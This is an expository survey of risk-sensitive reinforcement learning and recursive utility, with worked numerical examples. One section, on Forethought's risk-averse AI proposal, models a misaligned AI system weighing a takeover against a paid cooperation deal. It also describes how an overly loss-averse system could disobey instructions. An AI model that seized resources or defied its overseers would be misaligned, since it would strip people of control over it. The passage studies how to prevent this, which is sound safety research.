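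The summary of a sure amount is the amount itself. The median is monotone but not additive, and the variance is additive but not monotone. The certainty equivalent of an exponential utility has both properties for every coefficient, including the negative coefficients of an agent that likes risk. It becomes the mean as the coefficient goes to zero, the worst possible value as the coefficient goes to infinity, and the best possible value as the coefficient goes to minus infinity. A theorem shows that, for bounded random amounts, these certainty equivalents and their weighted averages are the only summaries that are both monotone and additive.

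The coin plans illustrate additivity. Before rounding, the −2.87 of the separate-coins plan is exactly twice the −1.43 of a single coin. The −3.33 of the one-coin plan is not twice that amount, because its two steps are not independent. Mu and colleagues point out that only the mean is additive for all pairs of random amounts, dependent or not, so a risk-averse measure cannot be additive for all of them.

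The theorem admits the averages as well as the exponential. One such average is half the mean plus half the worst case. It gives a single coin ½(−1) + ½(−2) = −1.5 and two separate coins −3, so it is additive. But the one-coin plan also gets −3, since it has the same mean and the same worst total as two separate coins. Additivity alone therefore does not make an agent averse to bad steps coming together. An agent that maximises expected utility can't use such an average, and for that agent only exponential and linear utility are additive.

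Additivity is useful because it lets an agent deal with unrelated risks one at a time. Mu and colleagues apply this to a firm whose employees make independent choices. If all the employees use the same monotone additive summary, their choices can never combine into a result that another set of available choices would beat at every quantile. If they use different summaries, or one that is not additive, the firm can end up with such a result.

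A learning agent that averages exp(−αG) cannot rank plans whose losses have no upper limit if the largest losses are not rare enough. The average is then infinite, so every such plan has a certainty equivalent of minus infinity, even if those losses make up only a small share of its risk.

### How discounting weakens risk aversion

When the agent discounts, the exponential no longer keeps its risk aversion constant over time. The return from step t onwards is multiplied by γᵗ in the total, so the agent's effective risk-aversion coefficient for that return is αγᵗ. With γ = 0.99 and α = 1, the coefficient falls to 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.007 after 500, by which point the agent is almost risk-neutral.

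Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz illustrate the effect with an example from a 1976 paper by Jaquette. Every second step, an agent chooses between two gambles. The bold one gives nothing immediately and, one step later, 8 or 0 with equal probability. The cautious one gives 1 immediately and, one step later, 8 with a probability of 10 per cent and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is ½, so when the agent chooses, the bold gamble is worth 4 or 0 (mean 2) and the cautious one is worth 5 or 1 (mean 1.4). With α = 1, the certainty equivalents are as follows.

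| Time of the choice | Effective coefficient | Bold gamble | Cautious gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.68 | 1.10 |
| Two steps later | 0.25 | 1.52 | 1.26 |
| Four steps later | 0.0625 | 1.88 | 1.36 |

The best plan is to act cautiously the first time and boldly every time after that, even though the agent faces the same state and options each time. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot do this. Jaquette proved that with finitely many states the best policy eventually stops changing, so a designer needs only a finite list of rules followed by a permanent one.

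An agent that replans along the way faces a deeper difficulty. If it treats the present as a new start, it uses the coefficient 1 again at its second choice and picks the cautious gamble, against its earlier plan. It can avoid this reversal by keeping z in its state, which acts as a clock running from the original start. Whether the clock makes sense depends on why the agent discounts. If the rewards are sums of money and γ reflects interest, a loss of 100 in twenty years is smaller in today's terms, and caring less about the risk is reasonable. But an injury in twenty years is as bad as one today, and it is hard to see why a machine should accept more risk of causing one just because it has been running for a long time.

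The obvious remedy is to stop discounting. With γ = 1, the coefficient stays at α, the state doesn't need to include the time, and a policy that depends only on the current state can be optimal again. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz note that applying the exponential to the total then gives the same equation as applying it recursively, step by step. They also warn that, without discounting, the expectations may be infinite, depending on how the process behaves.

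A simple case shows how strict the condition is. A machine loses 1 in each step, then continues with probability p or stops for good. The average of exp(−αG) is finite only if p · exp(α) is below 1. With p = 0.9, the machine runs for ten steps on average, so its expected total is −10. The certainty equivalent is −13.4 at α = 0.05 and −30.3 at α = 0.1, and it is minus infinity above about α = 0.105. Although the machine is certain to stop eventually, the certainty equivalent is finite only if the probability of a long run falls faster with its length than the exponential grows.

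This also affects designers who use γ as the probability that the process continues. For a risk-neutral agent, the expected total is the same whether later rewards are discounted by 0.99 per step or the process continues with probability 0.99 per step and rewards count in full. With exponential utility, the agent's caution stays constant only in the second version, but α must then stay below about 0.01 if the agent can lose 1 per step.

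### Learning the exponential from experience

An agent that does not know the probabilities has to estimate these averages from samples, which is harder than for ordinary returns. The most direct attempt fails completely. Q-learning replaces the average in the Bellman equation with a single observed reward and next state. If a programmer does this in the second form of the exponential equation, the logarithm cancels the exponential:

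−(1/α) ln exp(−α(r + V(s′))) = r + V(s′).

The agent then learns the ordinary mean, and its risk aversion has disappeared.

A learning algorithm could instead average on the exponential scale by estimating W. These estimates are correct on average, but the numbers quickly become too large to represent. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic cannot represent numbers above about e^709, and with α = 0.01, a total of −71,000 gives e^710.

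A better method uses the Itakura–Saito loss, which comes from speech processing. For an observed value y and an estimate x it is

D(y, x) = y/x − ln(y/x) − 1,

and its average is smallest when x equals the mean of y. Here y is exp(−α(r + V(s′))) and x is exp(−αV(s)), so their ratio is exp(−αδ), where δ = r + V(s′) − V(s) is the agent's surprise, the gap between its estimate and what it has just observed. Large totals drop out. With a step size η, the learning rule becomes

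V(s) ← V(s) + η(1 − exp(−αδ)).

The agent applies exponential utility to each surprise. For a single coin with α = 1, the estimate settles at −1.43. A result of 0 is then a surprise of +1.43 and moves the estimate by +0.76η, while a result of −2 is a surprise of −0.57 and moves it by −0.76η, so the two changes cancel on average.

The method is stable when the estimates are roughly right. Early in training they may not be, and a surprise of δ = −50 changes the estimate by about 5 × 10²¹ times the step size. The programmer can limit δ, but a risk-averse agent needs to learn from large bad surprises, and limiting them makes it less cautious than α implies.

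Actor-critic methods have a related weakness. One part of the program, the actor, adjusts the policy directly, while another, the critic, estimates values. Under exponential utility, an episode influences the actor in proportion to exp(−αG). With α = 1, if 99 episodes return 0 and one returns −10, that one episode gets 99.6 per cent of the weight. Subtracting the critic's estimate from every exponent keeps the numbers small enough to compute, but it scales all episodes from the same starting state equally, so the actor still learns almost everything from one episode, and the next batch may not contain one like it.

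With discounting, Q-learning also needs separate estimates for each time step, because the effective coefficient, αγᵗ, keeps changing. The algorithm can treat the agent as risk-neutral once αγᵗ is small enough. With γ = 0.99 and α = 1, αγᵗ takes 459 steps to drop below 0.01, so with that cutoff the table of Q-values has to be about 459 times as large as usual.

### Exponential utility over an AI's wealth

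In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to have this exponential utility u(w) over resources such as money and computing power, so that dangerous systems are easier to bargain with. The total w is what the system owns plus the present value of all the payments it will receive.

In the main example, α is 0.01 per dollar. A system whose goals differ from what its developers intended can rebel, with a 50 per cent chance of seizing an arbitrarily large amount and a 50 per cent chance of getting nothing. It can instead cooperate for a payment of x dollars, which it believes it has a 51 per cent chance of receiving. Utility never exceeds 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. Cooperating is worth 0.51(1 − exp(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 when x is more than 100 ln 51, or about 393.2. An offer of $394 is therefore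 enough, however much the system could seize. A risk-neutral system with the same beliefs would demand about 98 per cent of that amount. If the system discounts at 10 per cent a year, $394 is worth about the same as 10 cents a day for ever.

The coefficient can be too high as well as too low. If the system could also steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success, it would still prefer the 51 per cent chance of $394 at α = 0.01, but above about 0.07 it would prefer to steal. The coefficient can be much lower than 0.01, though this requires a larger offer. At α = 0.000001 the necessary offer is about $3.94 million, which Forethought considers affordable for a very capable system.

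The choice of the exponential rests on the properties described above. A system's aversion to risk would not fade as it grew richer, and trainers could judge its choices without knowing what it already owned or expected to receive. Because of additivity, an exponential agent that refuses each of several independent gambles also refuses them together. With many other utility functions, an agent that refuses a gamble once will accept a long series of independent copies of it, so a thoughtful system might conclude that it should stop being cautious.

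Discounting causes the same trouble here as in Jaquette's example, at least if the system keeps recalculating its wealth in current dollars while α stays at 0.01. For example, it might be offered a choice between $75 for certain and an even chance of $300, to be settled in five years. Today, at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the effective coefficient is 0.0062 per future dollar and the gamble has a certainty equivalent of $88, so the system prefers the gamble. In five years the coefficient will be 0.01 and the certainty equivalent $64, so the system will prefer the $75. Measuring wealth from a fixed date, as Forethought's training scheme does, removes the reversal.

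That scheme, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, keeps the rewards as they are and fits payments to them, reversing the usual order of design. At each step the trainer pays the system enough real money to make the increase in u(w) proportional to the discounted reward. These increases add up to the change in utility over the whole episode, so an ordinary algorithm that maximises expected return also maximises the expected utility of wealth. If every reward is 1 and is meant to raise utility by 0.1, a system that starts with nothing receives $10.54, then $11.78, then $13.35. The payments grow because each further dollar adds less utility. A tenth reward would require an infinite payment, so the trainer has to cap rewards and keep the scale small. The system also learns nothing about risk where only two returns are possible, such as pass and fail, because every agent then maximises the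 chance of the higher payment.

Exponential utility is bounded for gains but not for losses, and Forethought acknowledges that this could make a system obstructive. In its example, a system that scores blue paperclips positively and red ones negatively turns down a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. With α = 0.01, a score of −2,000 has a utility of about −485 million, so that chance lowers expected utility by 4.85, while unlimited blue paperclips can add at most 1. Forethought therefore advises against combining this utility with an unconstrained goal such as maximising human welfare, since the system might disobey any instruction that slightly raised the risk of a catastrophe.

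The main objection is that the training may not carry over. Developers can let a system practise on gambles worth a few dollars, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested a harmless version of that jump. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to make risk-averse choices at low stakes and then gave it hypothetical choices with astronomically high ones. The training and test stakes differed by up to 98 orders of magnitude. Before training, the model chose the safe "Cooperate" option about 2 per cent of the time. The results after training depended on the method:

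- Around 70 per cent after fine-tuning on worked risk-averse answers, with or without added questions in which several options tie for best.
- 52 per cent after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.
- 39 per cent with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs.

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models and concluded that the generalisation is real but too inconsistent to be a reliable failsafe. Even one successful rebellion could be too many, and 70 per cent still leaves three in ten choices wrong.

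In a follow-up, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues described the attitude instead of demonstrating it. They wrote statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control", together with the utility function, and trained four models to behave as if those statements were always in their instructions. When the researchers changed the form of the questions, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original format. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. Thornley co-authored both experimental papers, so the tests are not independent of the proposal.

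Some of the test questions used by Dhoot and colleagues reveal little about a model's coefficient of risk aversion, α. In one that they reproduce, option A has a 14 per cent chance of losing $70,000 and otherwise gains $28,000, while option B has a 22 per cent chance of the same loss and otherwise gains $890,000. The average gain is about $14,000 for A and $679,000 for B, yet at α = 0.01 the correct answer is A. The loss then carries a factor of e^700, which is so large that the agent in effect chooses the option with the smaller chance of losing. A model could answer correctly by following that rule, without having learned anything like an exponential. Dhoot and colleagues therefore added gambles close to the point of indifference, where the degree of risk aversion decides the answer. On these, the larger Gemma model, trained by their own method, was too cautious every time.

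## Applying risk aversion to the future at every step

A fisherman may not mind earning most of his income in three months of the year, yet refuse to sail into a storm for a larger catch. He tolerates uneven income but avoids risk. Neither method so far lets a designer set these two attitudes separately. Transforming each reward penalises a predictable lean month in the same way as a coin flip, and transforming the total ignores lean months. On the recursive view, the two attitudes need separate parameters, and the agent should apply its risk aversion at every step to the uncertain value of the rewards still to come.

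### Caring when uncertainty resolves

The theory starts with Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, who gave axioms for a person who cares when a lottery's uncertainty resolves as well as what it pays. Suppose a coin decides whether you lose 2 next year or nothing, and you can see it land either today or next year. Each sequence of payments has a probability of one half in both cases, so the expected value of a utility function over sequences can't distinguish them. Kreps and Porteus calculate values backwards instead:

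Vₜ = u(rₜ, E[Vₜ₊₁]).

The function u combines today's reward with the average value of the future. If the coin lands next year, the person averages the values of the two futures and then applies u. If it lands today, the person applies u to each value and then averages the results. The person therefore prefers the early coin when u curves upwards in its second argument, the value of the future, and the late coin when u curves downwards. The person is indifferent only when u is linear in that argument.

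A year later, *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) extended the theory to problems with a sequence of decisions and showed that dynamic programming still works for them.

### The Epstein–Zin formula

The best-known version comes from Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*. With cₜ for consumption at step t, it is

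Vₜ = [(1 − γ) cₜ^a + γ Cₜ^a]^(1/a), where a = 1 − 1/ψ,

Cₜ = (E[Vₜ₊₁^b])^(1/b), where b = 1 − θ.

The second line replaces the uncertain future with its certainty equivalent Cₜ, and the first combines Cₜ with present consumption. There are three parameters:

- γ is the discount factor and sets patience.
- ψ, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, sets tolerance for unevenness. A person with a small ψ wants consumption to be steady.
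- θ sets aversion to risk about the future.

(Economists usually write β for the discount factor and γ for risk aversion.)

An example with γ = ½ shows the separate effects of ψ and θ. A person who consumes the same amount forever has a value equal to that amount. Someone who will certainly consume 1 now and 4 at every later step has a value of 1.6 if ψ = ½ and 2.25 if ψ = 2, whatever θ is. If a coin flip decides whether all later consumption is 1 or 4, the certainty equivalent of that future is 1.6 if θ = 2 and 2.25 if θ = ½, whatever ψ is. A person with ψ = 2 and θ = 2 resembles the fisherman.

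If θ = 1/ψ, the two attitudes merge again and the preferences reduce to the ordinary additive kind, as *Collectivised Post-Retirement Investment* (2019) notes when applying the formula to pensions. Two parameters may also be too few. Once the standard version includes the possibility of death, a person's view of an adequate pension depends on the same parameters as their aversion to monetary risk, which the paper describes as unfortunate.

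Much of the formula's popularity comes from finance. According to *Existence and Uniqueness of Recursive Utility Models in Lp* (O'Neil, 2020), standard models don't explain well why shares have earned about 6 per cent a year more than safe assets, and models with Epstein–Zin preferences do better. This is evidence about investors, and it doesn't show that a machine should have such preferences. The formula is also awkward for reinforcement learning, because it only works with positive consumption, so it can't score a reward of −2, and because the equation for V may have no unique solution. O'Neil proves that it has one under certain conditions.

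### The exponential version

An exponential certainty equivalent accepts negative rewards. The recursion becomes

Vₜ = rₜ − (γ/α) ln E[exp(−αVₜ₊₁)].

The agent adds today's reward to γ times the certainty equivalent of tomorrow's uncertain value. *A Note on a New Class of Recursive Utilities* (Asienkiewicz and Jaśkiewicz, 2017) traces these preferences to Weil and then to Hansen and Sargent, who used them in control problems.

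Here α governs only risk. A designer who also dislikes unevenness across steps can set rₜ = f(reward), applying a per-step transformation inside the recursion. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Growth Model with Risk Sensitive Preferences*, call the resulting separation between aversion to risk and aversion to unevenness partial. The curve f also adds some risk aversion, so it can't penalise unevenness alone.

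Without discounting, this is the exponential Bellman equation from the previous section, so it gives the same answer as exponential utility over the total. With γ below 1, the two methods differ. For an uncertain reward r that arrives at the next step, the recursion averages exp(−αr) over the possible outcomes and then raises the result to the power γ, while the return transformation raises exp(−αr) to the power γ for each outcome before averaging. The recursion's result is at least as large, so for the same α and γ the recursive agent is at least as cautious.

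An agent that applies risk aversion to the future at every step also doesn't grow bolder with time. Asienkiewicz and Jaśkiewicz prove that, for bounded rewards and under some continuity conditions, a fixed policy that depends only on the current state is optimal. In Jaquette's example, the agent that transformed the discounted total acted cautiously at first and boldly from then on. Under the recursion, leaving out later rewards that are the same for both gambles, the bold one is worth 0.35 and the cautious one 1.05 at every choice, so the agent is cautious every time.

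Asienkiewicz and Jaśkiewicz work through a maintenance problem with γ = ½ and α = 1. The state x runs from 0 for a perfect system to 1 for a broken one, and the operator has three options:

- Replacement pays 5 − 5x and certainly returns the system to 0.
- An overhaul pays 5 − 3x and leads to 0 or 0.5 with equal probability.
- A minor repair pays 4 − x and leads to a random state anywhere between 0 and 1.

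The best policy is to replace the system below 0.447, overhaul it between 0.447 and 0.669, and make a minor repair above that. A risk-neutral operator with the same payoffs would replace it only below 0.25. Risk aversion makes replacement more attractive because only replacement has a certain result.

The fixed policy is also time-consistent. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) defines time consistency as the requirement that a policy optimal at the start remain optimal at every later decision point. A recursive agent meets this requirement because it plans backwards from the last step, using the same values for each step that it will use when it gets there.

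### One coin, two dates

With the recursion, however, it matters when the outcome becomes known. Suppose a fair coin determines whether the reward at step 10 is 0 or −2, counting the present as step 0, with α = 1 and γ = 0.9. There are no other rewards and no decisions to make. The coin is tossed either at step 1 or at step 10.

| Method | Coin lands at step 1 | Coin lands at step 10 |
|---|---|---|
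| Risk-neutral | −0.349 | −0.349 |
| Return transformation | −0.408 | −0.408 |
| Recursive | −0.415 | −0.500 |

The first row is the mean, −1, times 0.9¹⁰ (0.349), which gives −0.349. In the second row, the discounted total is either 0 or −0.697, and its certainty equivalent is −0.408 no matter when the coin lands.

If the coin lands at step 10, the recursive agent takes the certainty equivalent of the full, undiscounted gamble. This is −1.43, as for the single coin in earlier examples, and discounting it ten times gives −0.500. If the coin lands at step 1, the agent knows from then on whether its future is worth 0 or −2 × 0.9⁹ = −0.775. The certainty equivalent of this smaller gamble is −0.461, and discounting it once gives −0.415.

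Exponential utility penalises a gamble roughly in proportion to the square of its size. Discounting the gamble before applying the utility shrinks it, which cuts the penalty by a larger proportion than it cuts the mean. The effective risk-aversion coefficient for the coin is 0.9⁹ = 0.39 if the news comes at step 1 and 1 if it comes at step 10. In the terms of Kreps and Porteus, the function u for this recursion curves upwards whenever γ is below 1 and is straight when γ = 1.

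### Is it reasonable to pay for early news?

The recursive agent would give up 0.085 at step 0, about a quarter of the expected loss, to see the coin land at step 1 instead of step 10, even though it can't act on the result. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) illustrate this choice by asking whether you would pay to learn your lifetime consumption now if it were already fixed but unknown to you.

Early news often helps people make better decisions. Someone who learns in March that their income will fall in June, for example, can start saving. The ordinary Bellman equation accounts for these better decisions, so even a risk-neutral planner values such news. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) distinguish this planning value from the "pure psychic preference" for early or late resolution that the Kreps–Porteus model includes by design. The 0.085 reflects only this psychic preference.

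People might prefer early news because waiting makes them anxious. Others would rather not know, but the exponential recursion can't represent their preference, since a positive α with γ below 1 always favours early news. For a machine without anxiety, preferring early news seems wasteful. For example, a delivery robot with only one road to its destination gains nothing by buying a traffic forecast.

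One defence reads α as distrust of the model. The imagined opponent incurs a penalty for changing the probabilities, and in the recursion the agent discounts this penalty from the date when the coin lands. The penalty for changing a late coin is therefore smaller in present terms, so the opponent raises the chance of −2 to 88 per cent if the coin lands at step 10, but only to 68 per cent if it lands at step 1. This would make sense if the agent's model were less reliable about later events. But the formula treats the model as less reliable about every late event, including the toss of a coin that everyone knows to be fair.

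A better defence is that the alternatives also have drawbacks. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2019) report in *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk* that no existing model of preferences over time has, in general, all three properties named in the title. They find special conditions, for choices about saving and investment, under which an older model has all three. Duffie and Epstein (1992) treat concern about when uncertainty is resolved as the main "cost" of separating attitudes to time and risk, and consider that cost reasonable.

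In a machine, the preference for early news is best treated as a side effect. Its size depends on how much the agent discounts between the news and the payment. With γ = 0.99 in the coin example, the agent would pay only about 3 per cent of the expected loss to get the news early. The effect matters most for an agent that discounts heavily and can spend resources on information.

### Choosing a plan that is worse in every outcome

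A more serious objection is that some recursive preferences violate monotonicity, the principle that an agent should prefer one plan to another beforehand if the first turns out better in every state of the world. "Better" here refers to the agent's own ranking of sequences whose rewards are certain.

Epstein–Zin preferences can fail this test. One example is the agent with γ = ½, ψ = 2 and θ = 2. Plan A gives 4.2 now and then either 1 or 4 at every later step, depending on a coin flip. Plan B gives 1 now and then either 4 or 9.

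| | Value if the coin lands badly | Value if it lands well | Value before the coin lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2.32 | 4.10 | 2.75 |
| Plan B | 2.25 | 4.00 | 2.81 |

The agent picks B, although A is better whichever way the coin lands. The power function in the formula measures risk in proportion to the amounts at stake. The good future is four times the bad one in plan A, but just over twice the bad one in plan B. The agent therefore deducts more for A's risk than A gains over B in either outcome.

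A defender of Epstein–Zin preferences can point out that A is not better at every step, since B always gives more later. These preferences would never rank a plan below another if it gave at least as much at every step in every outcome. The failure arises only when one plan gives more now and the other gives more later. But most long plans involve that trade-off, and a designer who simulated both outcomes would find that A does better in each and still see the agent choose B.

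Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017), in *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*, worked out which recursive preferences satisfy the principle. The exponential version does, and so do Uzawa–Epstein preferences, in which the discount factor varies with present consumption. Several of the models that Epstein, Zin and Weil proposed do not, but two special cases of the Epstein–Zin formula do. When θ = 1/ψ, the formula is ordinary additive utility, and as ψ approaches 1, it becomes the exponential recursion with the logarithm of consumption as the reward.

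The exponential passes because it is translation invariant, meaning that adding 1 to every possible future value adds exactly 1 to the certainty equivalent. Suppose plan A gives d more than plan B now and at most d/γ less in each possible future. The certainty equivalent of A's future value is then at most d/γ lower than B's. After discounting by γ, that loss is at most d, so it is no larger than the present gain.

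Under translation invariance, the agent's aversion to a given gamble can't fade as its prospects improve, so a designer who wants it to take larger risks when it is doing well has to give up either the recursion or monotonicity. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026) show in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* that this restriction also applies when the agent does not know the probabilities. They prove that every monotone recursive preference in their framework can also be written as a certainty equivalent of the discounted total. This makes the recursive view close to the return transformation, but this certainty equivalent can depend on when the agent learns things as well as on the distribution of the total, so the same coin can be worth −0.415 or −0.500.

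Monotonicity also makes the risk parameter easier to interpret. Bommier and Le Grand (2019) prove in *Risk Aversion and Precautionary Savings in Dynamic Settings* that greater risk aversion always raises savings for long-lived savers with uncertain incomes and monotone recursive preferences.

### Transforming surprises

An agent that doesn't know the probabilities can still learn recursive values by transforming its prediction errors. Mihatsch and Neuneier introduced a simple form of this in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002). The prediction error is

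δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

which is the surprise from the previous section, now with discounting and Q-values. Ordinary Q-learning, with a step size η, adds ηδ to the old estimate. Mihatsch and Neuneier multiply δ by 1 − k when it is positive and by 1 + k when it is negative, with k between 0 and 1 for a risk-averse agent.

Suppose the old estimate is −1, the agent receives −0.5, and the best Q-value in the next state is −1. With γ = 0.9, the reward plus the discounted next value is −0.5 − 0.9 = −1.4, so δ = −0.4. With k = ½ and η = 0.1, the transformed error is −0.6 and the estimate falls to −1.06. Ordinary Q-learning would have lowered it to −1.04. If δ were +0.4 instead, the estimate would rise only to −0.98.

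For a fair coin between 0 and −2, the estimate settles where the two adjustments balance, which is −1.5 for k = ½ and approaches the worst case, −2, as k approaches 1. Doubling the stakes doubles the estimate, from −1.5 to −3, but more than doubles the exponential certainty equivalent with α = 1, from −1.43 to −3.33. A designer who doesn't know the scale of the rewards may therefore find k easier to choose than α. The update also avoids the enormous numbers that the exponential can produce, because the transformed error is never more than twice the original.

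Shen, Tobia and colleagues generalised the method in another paper titled *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2014) by applying a utility function to the prediction error δ. Once learning settles, the average transformed error in each state is zero, so each value is a certainty equivalent of the next reward plus the discounted next value. If the function is 1 − exp(−αδ), the values follow the exponential recursion, except that the agent discounts the next value before taking the certainty equivalent. The coin is then worth −0.488 if it lands at step 10 and −0.408 if it lands at step 1, so the agent still prefers early news.

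Brain imaging suggests that people learn in a similar way. Shen and colleagues scanned volunteers while they made a sequence of investment decisions. The risk-sensitive model fitted the volunteers' choices significantly better than ordinary Q-learning. Its transformed errors correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, which many earlier experiments had linked to prediction errors. Its Q-values correlated with activity in the striatum, cingulate cortex and insula, but ordinary Q-values did not. Niv, Edlund and colleagues had already reported related evidence in *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain* (2012). Their volunteers learned by trial and error about cues whose rewards had equal means but different variances. The values the researchers inferred from signals in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, reflected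 each cue's risk and rose and fell with the volunteers' risk aversion.

The correlation with transformed errors is weaker evidence than it sounds, because transformed and ordinary errors always have the same sign and often have similar sizes. The Q-values are stronger evidence, because only the risk-sensitive ones matched the brain activity. Neither experiment shows that the brain performs this calculation. Copying people also would not always make an agent careful. The curves that Shen and colleagues fitted agree with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose, in which people typically avoid risk over gains but seek it over losses.

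### How much data the recursion needs

Learning the exponential recursion can take an enormous amount of data. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning with a Generative* *Model*, study an agent that can query a simulator for any state and action, with rewards between 0 and 1. For small errors ε, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of samples that suffices to learn the Q-values is

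S·A / (ε²(1 − γ)²α²) · exp(α/(1 − γ)),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The best earlier guarantee had 2α/(1 − γ) in the exponent. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the new result reduces the exponential factor from about 485 million to about 22,000. An earlier lower bound rules out a smaller exponent for the hardest problems.

The exponential factor comes from rare disasters. The largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), so a single transition can reduce the agent's return by about that much. At γ = 0.9 and α = 1, a loss of 10 noticeably affects the certainty equivalent even if its probability is only about e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000, and the agent needs roughly 22,000 samples to see it once. At γ = 0.99 with the same α, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, and no simulator could supply that many samples. A designer who wants an agent to look further ahead has to lower α in proportion to 1 − γ or rely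 on knowledge of the problem that the worst-case analysis doesn't use.

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't collect more samples where it needs them. For this setting, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) prove in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* that the amount of data needed again has an unavoidable exponential dependence on α/(1 − γ) in the worst case. This amount also grows when the policy that collected the data rarely visited the states and actions that the best policy would use.

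### Separating discounting from risk without the recursion

Moghimi and colleagues separate time from risk in a different sense, by applying the risk measure to the total and letting the designer choose any discount schedule. One option is hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + t), so the agent is impatient about short delays but relatively patient about long ones.

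In their grid example, an agent commits to one of six targets at increasing distances. The second pays 70 or nothing with equal odds, the fourth pays 20 for certain, and the sixth and farthest pays 40 or 30. Combining two discount schedules with three levels of risk aversion gives six different best targets:

| Risk aversion | Constant discounting, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic discounting |
|---|---|---|
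| None | Second | First |
| α = 0.5 | Third | Fifth |
| α = 1.5 | Fourth | Sixth |

Switching to hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and both risk-averse agents choose farther ones. It lowers the value of every target, but in different proportions. The discount weight halves between the first target and the second, whereas under constant discounting it falls by 36 per cent, so the risk-neutral agent chooses the nearer gamble, which pays 40 or nothing. Between the fourth target and the sixth, the weight falls by only a third, compared with 59 per cent under constant discounting, so a risk-averse agent gives up less by choosing a farther target.

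The method has no parameter like Epstein and Zin's ψ for unevenness, and its state must also include the date and a record of past rewards. But the agent has no preference for early news and stays time-consistent. The agent still becomes less cautious over time, as in Jaquette's example. Moghimi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the objective becomes almost risk-neutral about the distant future. They use this to simplify infinite-horizon problems by having the agent follow its risk-averse policy up to a chosen horizon and a risk-neutral one after that. An agent that uses the exponential recursion instead applies the same α at every step.

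## Choosing the transformation from how rewards grow

With the methods so far, the designer decides how risk-averse the agent should be. The physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators think that the way rewards accumulate already determines this. An expected value averages over many imagined copies of an agent, but a real agent lives through only one sequence. Peters and Adamou (2018) therefore propose in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* that an agent should maximise the long-run growth of its wealth along that one sequence. Their approach is called ergodicity economics, in which a quantity is ergodic if its average over many copies at one moment equals its average over time in a single run.

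When independent rewards add up, the two averages are equal. If a fair coin flip subtracts 0 or 2 from the total at each step, the average loss over any long run is about 1 per step, so f is a straight line and the four plans tie, as they do for any risk-neutral agent. On this view, caution becomes worthwhile when gains and losses scale with what the agent already has.

### A favourable gamble that ruins nearly everyone

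In the standard example, a fair coin multiplies the agent's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The expected factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5 per cent per round. But over many rounds heads and tails come up about equally often, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is therefore √0.9 ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5 per cent.

An agent that starts with 100 has four equally likely results after two rounds: 225, 90, 90 and 36. They average 110.25, but only one of them is above 100. Over more rounds, the mean and the median move much further apart.

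| Rounds | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Chance of ending above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 90 | 25% |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.52 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ | about 0.01% |

The mean keeps rising because a shrinking number of runs end with enormous fortunes.

Suppose now that the agent can stake a fraction F of its wealth in each round and keep the rest. Its wealth is then multiplied by 1 + 0.5F or 1 − 0.4F, and the long-run growth rate per round is

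g(F) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5F) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4F) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²).

The expression in the last bracket is largest when 0.1 = 0.4F, so the best stake is F = 0.25. This is the Kelly fraction, named after John Kelly, who published the rule in 1956. Growth is then ½ ln 1.0125 ≈ 0.0062, or about 0.6 per cent per round. Growth falls to zero at F = 0.5, and an agent that stakes more than half its wealth each time will lose nearly everything in the long run, but expected wealth is highest at F = 1.

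An agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth makes the same choice. Peters and Adamou call the logarithm the ergodicity transformation for this process, meaning the function of wealth whose step-to-step changes have the same average over time as over copies of the process. They prove that every utility function with a sufficiently smooth inverse matches some growth process. A designer who knew how wealth changes could work out the utility function without asking anyone about their attitude to risk.

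### Where the per-step and return transformations agree

For wealth that multiplies, the logarithm removes the choice between transforming each step and transforming the total. If x₀ is the starting wealth and x_T the wealth after T rounds, then

ln(x_T/x₀) = ln(x₁/x₀) + ln(x₂/x₁) + … + ln(x_T/x_{T−1}).

For example, if wealth goes from 100 to 150 and then to 90, the changes in log wealth are 0.405 and −0.511. They add up to −0.105, which is ln(90/100).

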